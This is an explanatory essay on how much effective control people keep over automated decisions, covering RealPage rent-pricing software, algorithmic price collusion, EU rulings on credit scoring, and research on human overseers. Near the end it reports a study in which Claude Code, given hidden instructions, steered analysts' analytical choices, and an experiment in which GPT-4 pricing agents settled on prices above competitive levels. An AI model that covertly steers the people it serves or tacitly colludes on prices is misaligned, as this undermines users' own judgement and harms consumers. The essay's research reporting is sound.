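There is less data from real markets. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds which use AI to choose their investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Faster trading could make a crash worse, but it could also help prices recover, and the figure does not show which effect is larger. A survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in the same year found that only 2% of financial firms' uses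 of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure covers everything from customer service to fraud detection, so it is a poor measure of how autonomous trading systems are.

For now, American regulators mostly rely on limits that apply to every order, whether a person or a program placed it. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major exchanges are extending their hours into the night from 6 December 2026, mainly to serve investors overseas. Fewer people trade at night, so a large order can move prices further.

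The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of two prices, the closing price and the last sale before 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. A share that closed at $100 and last sold for $90 could therefore trade between $72 and $120 overnight.

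At night, unlike in the daytime, trading will not pause automatically when a share's price reaches the edge of the band. Staff at the exchange where the share is listed can halt trading in it for the rest of the night session. The SEC's order therefore leaves that decision to a person when few people are watching the market, but the bands limit how far the price can move in the meantime.

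## Rent-setting software and the landlords who used it

Software that sets rents is much slower than the trading programs of May 2010, which acted too fast for anyone to follow. It recommends one price a day for each type of apartment in a building, so a person has time to disagree. The largest American supplier is RealPage, a Texas company. Its products covered about 4.2 million homes in 2023, around a tenth of all rentals in American metropolitan areas, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). Landlords who used them kept the right to reject any price. But in August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, accusing it of helping landlords align their rents instead of competing.

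### From pooled data to a daily rent

The most detailed account of the software is the government's amended complaint, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It quotes internal documents and testimony, but it is one side's case, and RealPage settled before trial. The complaint mainly concerns two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management.

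Every night, RealPage received details of its clients' leases, including rents after discounts, renewal offers and the number of people who had visited or applied. Landlords do not publish most of this. RealPage collected similar data through its other products, which covered more than 16 million homes, many of them in buildings that did not use its pricing software.

The software then forecast how many apartments of each floor plan would be vacant and how many people would apply. If leasing ran ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommended a new rent. It could also recommend an increase when the building's own supply and demand were in balance, if rents at competing buildings had gone up. To calculate the size of the change, it used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent. It could recommend a rent above the top of the local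 range, but never one below the bottom.

By 9:30 the next morning, the property manager was supposed to accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, with a written business reason each time. The reason had to cite information the software did not have, such as building work, and not just a preference for another price. A RealPage pricing adviser read the reason, and if the adviser disagreed, the matter went to the manager's boss. Some landlords had their own staff review the reasons, after training and certification by RealPage.

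Finally, the software turned the floor plan's rent into a price for each apartment and lease length. It raised the price of leases that would end when many other apartments were likely to be empty. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this step also used data on competitors' expiring leases. A manager who used that setting but rejected every recommendation would still have charged rents that partly reflected competitors' private data.

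Landlords could also set the software to accept its recommendations automatically. By default, this setting allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent of $2,000 could rise to $2,160 within a week without anyone reviewing it. RealPage told its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn the setting on with a limit of 0%, which accepted no changes. The adviser then only had to persuade the client to raise the limit.

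### Why the two sides count differently

Press reports said that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations. RealPage (2024) replied that clients accepted them at rates "far lower than has been falsely alleged", but gave no figure. The Justice Department later published several, covering new leases from January 2017 to June 2023:

| Distance of the final rent from the recommendation | Share of rents | Range if the software recommends $2,000 |
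|---|---|---|
| Within 1% (RealPage's definition of acceptance) | 40–50% | $1,980–$2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,950–$2,050 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,900–$2,100 |

RealPage counts how often managers departed from the software's recommendation, which by its definition was at least half the time. The government measures how close the final rent came to the recommendation, because a manager who raises the rent by $40 when the software recommends a $70 increase has still partly followed it. One RealPage employee also thought closeness was a better measure of the software's influence.

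Both measures can mislead. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,040, and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000. She has rejected the recommendation, yet her rent is within 2.5% of it. If most recommended daily changes are small, a manager who ignored them all could still set rents within 5% of the recommendations most of the time. The 85% figure is therefore weaker evidence of the software's influence than it looks.

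RealPage's count errs in the other direction because it treats each day separately. If a manager accepts five of ten recommendations to raise the rent by 2%, her acceptance rate is 50%, but the rent rises by about 10%. Neither measure shows what she would have charged without the software.

### Who set the rent?

RealPage says its customers set their own rents, could always refuse its recommendations and were never punished for refusing. The government says a landlord who turned on automatic acceptance had in effect handed over the pricing. Both claims can be true, because the landlords had formal authority throughout and the dispute is about how hard it was to use that authority.

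Rejecting the software's recommendations took a property manager modest effort. If each rejection took five minutes, a manager with eight floor plans could spend 40 minutes rejecting everything or a moment accepting it. Rejecting also risked an argument in front of her boss. A weaver who ignored the power loom faced far worse, and managers departed from the recommendations too often to have been rubber-stamping them. But because accepting was easier, managers would tend to accept recommendations when the disagreement was too small to be worth the trouble. Pay may also have encouraged them to accept, since clients of RealPage's advisory service agreed to bring leasing agents' commissions into line with revenue growth.

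The manager's employer, by contrast, had chosen the software and could change the limits on automatic acceptance. One client valued RealPage's checks because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion. For a landlord like that, the software was a way to control its own staff. Some effective control moved from the manager to her employer.

Landlords as a group may have gained even more. Like Hayek's tin buyer, a single landlord in a competitive city has little control over the going price, because tenants who dislike an increase can move down the street. If the buildings down the street raise their rents too, fewer tenants leave. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". If the government is right, the software took decisions away from individuals and gave landlords a collective power over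 rents that none had alone.

Competition usually punishes a business that declines to do what its rivals do. Here it would have rewarded a landlord for refusing to follow the software, because one who undercut the others could have filled more apartments. The Council of Economic Advisers (2024) argued in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* that obstacles to overriding the software therefore matter, because they can keep rents high when some landlords would earn more by cutting them.

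The landlords' beliefs about their own independence are hard to determine. In 2020, dozens of senior people from competing firms joined weekly video calls to share what their companies were doing. The organiser told them that afterwards "we hang up and make our own decisions". He may have meant it, but antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, so anyone on such a call had a good reason to claim independence. Another landlord described a different RealPage product, which used subscribers' private data to suggest rents, as "classic price fixing".

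### How much rents rose

RealPage's defence is that its software follows supply and demand, which in a weak market often means cutting rents to keep apartments full (*Revenue Management FAQs*, 2022). Calder-Wang and Kim found good evidence for this in data on large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used pricing software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it, and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments.

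However, coordination would also produce high rents and empty apartments in a boom. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. In their model, better forecasting alone cannot cause this combination, but rising costs in those neighbourhoods could.

To account for costs, they modelled how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then estimated what landlord costs would explain the actual rents, first if each landlord maximised its own profit and then if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. True costs should not depend on how similar a building's competitors are. Before RealPage bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options, in December 2017, the costs implied by joint profit came closer to meeting this condition. For the period after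 the purchase the test was inconclusive, and there was no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate from the gap between the two kinds of pricing that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent of an affected apartment in 2019. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year over 4.2 million apartments, though they give the total as about $1.5 billion. They never saw the algorithm, so they cannot say how any coordination came about. Their test shows only which of two simple descriptions fits the data better. Another possibility is that pooled data changed rents even though each landlord acted alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) begins to develop a method for distinguishing this from collusion.

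The Council of Economic Advisers, which advised President Biden, arrived at a much higher figure of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Its method starts from a standard formula:

markup as a share of rent = 1 ÷ elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives it as 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all large apartment buildings together, since tenants have fewer places to go when all of them raise rents. The appendix assumes that the elasticity for a coordinating group falls in a straight line from the first figure to the second as the group grows. If the landlords of a quarter of apartments coordinate, it is about 4.08, and the markup rises by 3.6 percentage points, from 20.9% to 24.5% of rent.

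This calculation assumes that landlords coordinated, so it cannot be evidence that they did. It also relies on city-wide averages and on elasticities from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, who have since revised them. But it leaves out landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do, so the council called its total a lower bound.

A PYMNTS article, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives a reason to expect the software to have a small effect on rents. Landlords usually hesitate to raise rents because tenants may leave for a competitor, but a competitor whose building is nearly full has little room for them. Each landlord can then raise rents alone with less risk, so coordinating with others adds less. An effect of between $25 and $70 a month seems plausible on this evidence. That would matter to a tenant, but even the council thought a housing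 shortage was the main cause of high rents.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

RealPage's clients knew they shared a supplier, but pricing programs may also be able to keep prices high when their owners share nothing.

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations in which simple learning programs sold competing products. Each program began by trying prices at random. It kept a running score of the profit each price tended to bring, given the prices in the previous round, and increasingly chose the price with the best score. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their extra profits over that level were typically 70% to 90% of what a monopoly would have gained.

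The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price, while undercutting earns 15 once, then 5, 7 and 9 as prices recover. A seller that undercuts makes 36 over four rounds instead of 40, so a program that has learned this keeps its price high.

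The simulations show that prices can be high without an agreement between sellers, but not that this happens often. They modelled a few sellers in a stable market, and learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. If a program set one rent a day, 400,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program might then face competitors that behave differently from the simulated ones.

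In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the effect at German petrol stations. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Stations that adopted the software increased their margins if they had local competitors, but not if they had none. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is hard to explain by better forecasting, which should also have helped stations without competitors.

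The study of German petrol stations is the best evidence from a real market, but the researchers could not observe the programs, and some competing stations may have bought from the same supplier. Petrol suits this kind of pricing unusually well. Every station sells nearly the same product, and German stations have to report price changes at once, so a program can detect a price cut within minutes. Apartments, however, differ from one another, and a tenant who has signed a lease usually stays for a year.

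Language models may not need the long training that Calvano's pricing algorithms did. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, set prices in a similar simulated market. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, pairs of models were charging more than the competitive price. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

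That market was as artificial as Calvano's, and a newer model could behave differently. But the experiment removes one reason to think such pricing could not arise in practice. It also shows that a person can have considerable effective control without realising it, since whoever writes the instructions may not expect one sentence to change the price.

### The law in 2026

American courts usually treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its effects. In the main case brought by renters, however, the court applied the more lenient "rule of reason", under which it weighs an arrangement's harms against its benefits. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), it did so partly because landlords had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm and nothing enforced the alleged conspiracy. The right to refuse the software's prices therefore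 helped landlords in court, however hard it was for their managers to use.

The case ended without a verdict when the court approved the settlements in October 2026, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate held for all seven years the settlements cover, renters paid about $9 billion extra, of which the fund would return roughly 4%.

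The Justice Department proposed its own settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, apart from narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least a year old and do not come from a current lease.

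Other terms cover the manager's morning review of prices. RealPage may not make it harder for a landlord to reject a recommended price, or reward a landlord for accepting one. Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance, and the software must be as able to recommend prices below the local range as above it. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

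RealPage settled with the federal government without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Several landlords have settled separately. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, paid a group of states $7 million, according to WSOC-TV. The station also reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case after the federal deal.

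Courts have been more sympathetic to software that does not pool private data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software, whose recommendations they were free to reject. McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not adequately cover even RealPage's methods and that legislators need to act.

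New York and California have both passed laws on pricing software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from two or more of them, whether or not the data are public. The ban applies even if a manager reviews each rent and is free to reject it. RealPage challenged the law in November 2025 as a restriction on its speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also protects the right to refuse an algorithm's prices, by forbidding anyone who uses or distributes the algorithm to coerce others into adopting them.

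The federal judgment makes it a little easier for property managers to refuse the software's prices, which should give them back some effective control. It also somewhat limits how much the software can draw on competitors' information. But it does not require anyone to look at a rent before a tenant pays it, whereas some laws on credit decisions let applicants ask for a human review. A landlord can still set wide limits and let the software automatically accept its own prices within them.

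Human review of rents may matter less to tenants than whether landlords compete. Ten landlords using separate programs could undercut one another even with no human review, while ten careful managers might not if they all worked from the same private data. The rules are weakest where separate programs learn not to undercut each other, as Calvano's did. Two landlords using such programs could avoid competing without an agreement or each other's private data, even if both were free to reject every price.

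## Credit scores and the legal test of who decided

A property manager who follows pricing software at least works for the landlord who chose it. In consumer lending, one company often calculates the credit score and another issues the refusal, so each can say that the other decided.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

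A lender in this position usually can't explain a low score either, because it never receives the details. The agency knows why the score is low but has no authority over the loan, which is formally the lender's decision.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

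The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. If a bank employee signs each refusal, the bank can say that a person decided, and the agency can say that it only supplied the score.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) holds that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the judgment as the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

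The Court reached this result in three steps. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. And the score affected people significantly, since the referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The Court added that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything, or get one from the bank, which did not have the information.

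Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. The German judges doubted that a German law on scoring provides one, but the Court left that for them to decide.

The ruling comes close to applying a test of effective control instead of formal authority. But a high refusal rate is an imperfect measure of a score's influence. Suppose that 200 applicants have low scores and a bank refuses 196 of them. If its staff would have refused 190 of those 196 without seeing any score, the score changed six decisions. If they would have refused only 96, it changed 100. The refusal rate is 98% in both cases. The same difficulty arose with the superior who never overrules her subordinate.

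A court could hardly rerun thousands of loan applications without the scores, so the refusal rate is a reasonable substitute. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on those scores, but the Court did not say how high the refusal rate must be to show this.

The ruling could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner said on the day of the ruling that companies often use AI systems for similar preparatory work. An employer whose software ranks job applicants might be in the same position as a bank if its recruiters seldom look below the top of the list.

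### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed she had very good credit.

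In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form the person can understand. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result. Someone who learns that she would have passed with two more years at the same address can check whether the agency recorded her address correctly. If the score depended on her age, she would have nothing to correct, but she might have grounds for a discrimination complaint.

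Companies can no longer rely on trade secrecy alone to refuse access. They must show the information they claim is secret to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

Using these rights can take far more effort than most people would make. An Austrian court decided in CK's favour in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision because it thought the agency had already said enough. The European ruling came more than five years later, over a contract worth €120 a year, and the case still had to go back to Vienna. An explanation can give a borrower some effective control over the next decision, but it rarely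 comes in time to change the one she asked about.

### Amendments and delays

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company that claims an automated decision is necessary for a contract may have to explain why a person could not have made it just as well. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have decided would no longer count against the company. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was also moving Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

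The Council, which represents national governments, restored the prohibition but kept most of the change to contracts. Its April compromise preserves the existing structure, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would still let a company automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, which it had not done as of mid-November.

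An earlier dispute began when Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged suspected fraud. In three of the cases, a court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute that Turki describes, the Commission's amendment would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers.

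A reviewer with authority but no information would be in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

The EU's AI Act contains a more detailed duty of human oversight. It treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as "high-risk". Makers of these systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. Firms that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

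These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, as the National Law Review reports. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the oversight duty itself did not change.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Both laws assume that a suitable person can correct a machine. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, challenged this assumption in a 2022 paper that examined 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may disagree with the software, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

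Green first objects that people are bad at the task. In experiments, they often follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice because they cannot tell which is which. Explaining the software's reasoning does not reliably help, and can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Telling officials to use their judgement does not give them the information they need to use it well.

The second objection is that an agency may adopt flawed software if an official has to approve each result, even though it would hesitate to let the software decide alone. The rule makes the software look safe without making it any better. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official, who may have had a few minutes per case and no way to detect the fault. On this view, oversight does harm when it persuades the public to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

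Green would keep people in these decisions, but he would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all. The agency would also have to show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works, which agencies now take for granted. The public would then review and approve the plan.

A large European experiment supports the first objection. In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair and others used one that discriminated, but both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination, and many said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness.

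The applicants were invented, so a recruiter might have taken more care with real careers at stake. But care alone would not be enough, because discrimination is often impossible to see in a single case. If a system refuses 30% of women and 20% of equally qualified men, each refusal may look reasonable to the person reviewing it. Finding the difference requires comparing hundreds of results, which an employee who approves applications one at a time never does.

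### What happens when people overrule the machine

A reviewer who often disagrees with the software is not rubber-stamping, but may still do harm. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied this in 15 American firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they wanted.

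The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare offices that had it with offices that did not yet. In data on about 300,000 hires, workers chosen with the test stayed about 15% longer. This matters because people in these jobs often leave within months, and the firm then has to pay to train someone new.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li then counted how often managers hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of either. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the applicants available to them were similar. If managers had made the exceptions because they learned something in an interview that the test had missed, their choices should have turned out well.

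This result is especially hard to explain away because green applicants whom managers passed over, but who were hired at the same place later, tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants the managers had preferred. The researchers also checked whether managers had given up longer stays in exchange for higher productivity, and found no sign that they had. The managers had effective control, since they changed who got the job, but on average the firm would have done better if they had used it less.

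This evidence is about the average exception in one type of job. Some exceptions were probably good, and a manager choosing an engineer may learn more from an interview than one choosing a data-entry clerk would.

In lending, Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta found a case in which discretion helped. Their field experiment, published in 2020, involved firms that use a machine-learning model's ratings to decide how much credit to give their business customers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of lenders a slider to adjust the rating within limits, and gave the others only the rating. The lenders with the slider later had better lending results.

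Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the hiring study, where managers decided for themselves how many exceptions to make. The results may differ because suppliers have more information to add. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years and know that its warehouse has burned down or that it has just won a large contract, before this reaches a database. A manager who has talked to an applicant for half an hour has much less to add. The slider also limited how far a lender could depart from the model, which reduced the damage a mistaken hunch could do.

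The average can also hide large differences between people. In a study first circulated in 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to a case's most striking details.

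Machines do not always decide better than people. In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported an experiment in which a judge saw risk scores for a random selection of cases. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have been less accurate. Whether a human reviewer helps depends on the reviewer, the machine and the information each has, so a law requiring human review cannot guarantee better decisions.

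### Changing outcomes and improving them

Some arithmetic shows why good overrides are difficult. Suppose that a system makes a yes-or-no decision on 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong, and that three reviewers check the same applications:

| Reviewer | Decisions overruled | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrules at random | 200 | 20 | 180 | 260 |
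| Overrules selectively | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

The second reviewer changes four times as many outcomes as the third and makes the system much worse. In general:

change in errors = number of overrides × (1 − 2q)

Here q is the share of overruled decisions that the machine had got wrong. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if q is above one half. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the decisions the reviewer overrules must therefore be more than five times as likely to be wrong as the average decision. If the machine improves until it is wrong 2% of the time, they must be more than 25 times as likely. As the machine improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start to add more errors than they correct.

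The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a bank would not. If a bank earns €10 on a loan that is repaid and loses €50 on one that is not, it should overrule a refusal only when it is at least 83% sure that the applicant will repay. An applicant who needs a car to get to work may think a much lower figure is fair, so an override that is an improvement for the borrower can be a mistake for the bank.

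Reviewers also learn about only some of their mistakes. If a loan officer approves an applicant the system marked for refusal, the bank will find out whether that person repays, but if she refuses one it marked for approval, nobody will ever know whether that person would have repaid. She can make bad refusals for years and still believe that she judges risk well. Her employer is also more likely to blame her for a loan that fails than for a good customer she turned away, which gives her a reason to accept the system's refusals and to add some of her own.

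A high override rate, like that of the property managers who used RealPage's software, shows that people have some control, but not that they use it well. Requiring a human reviewer may not give the people in charge of a firm more control. One landlord valued RealPage's software as a check on its own staff. An owner who limits the exceptions hiring managers can make may likewise gain effective control by leaving more to the machine.

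The applicant has a different interest from either of them. She may not care whether a person or a program refuses her, as long as somebody can recognise a mistake and reverse it. To do that, a reviewer needs facts the system lacked, such as the applicant's report that a debt record is out of date. An employee who looks again at the same score has no such facts, but the applicant can supply them by using her right under Article 22 to give her view and contest the decision.

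## AI agents at work: what human approval changes

A loan officer reviews one decision at a time. A programmer using an AI agent gives it a goal, and the agent reads files, writes code, runs commands and checks the results, sometimes for hours. She may approve a hundred small steps before she puts her name to the finished work.

At some companies, agents already write most of the code. In October 2026, Infobae reported on a securities filing by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In a post that month, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is rougher than a count of code because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's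 own models.

People have kept the larger decisions. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, a group that tests AI systems, which saw no sign that four leading AI companies left their research agendas or budgets to agents. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. People could therefore hand over nearly all the typing and still have effective control, as long as they really make the remaining judgement calls.

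### A trial with hidden coin flips

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of this. The trial took place at Anthropic with 50 professional analysts who had experience using statistics to separate cause from coincidence. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from an invented farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service for farms that signed up. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analyst had to estimate the gain and recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

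The task involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their level of productivity | Compare how their productivity changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those that signed up |
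| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. A coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to drop it if the data clearly favoured the other. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts guessed that the agent had these instructions.

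Coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts' choices can be compared with what they would have chosen anyway, which an approval log doesn't allow. If the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time. Across the four analytical decisions, they agreed with it 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. On the simplest reading, the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option either way.

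When the agent disagreed with a position that an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

An analyst could refuse the agent's suggestion by typing one sentence, but in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent usually stated its preference before the analysts stated theirs, when many of them probably had no view yet. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

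### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With only 50 people, the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice that size.

However, the agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the steps before it. Suppose that the service raises yield per hectare by 6% but yield per dollar by only 1%. It then clears the board's threshold only if the analyst chose the first measure, and either way the analyst needs little advice about what to recommend. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone, whereas always guessing the more common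 recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The agent also made the analysts' work better. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative that wanted a competent analysis should have wanted its analysts to use the agent, even though doing so would have left the choice of measure largely to chance. The analysts became more reliable but had less control, because the agent reduced errors that anyone would consider wrong while also influencing the choice between two reasonable measures of productivity.

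Several features of the trial may have exaggerated the agent's influence. Hidden instructions told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. The trial used only one task, with invented data and no real farmers for a bad decision to harm. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years of analysis experience or less. The researchers also registered their plan only after 17 people had started, though an effect of 72 points is too large for the late registration to explain.

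In ordinary use, no coin toss decides which side an agent favours, but agents still tend to make the same choices. When the researchers gave the agent no side to take, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts everywhere followed such a default 86% of the time, independently on each decision, 55% of them would make the same four analytical choices, compared with 6% if they chose at random. Readers could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Social science is not yet in this position, since only 20% of the 1,260 quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026 used coding agents.

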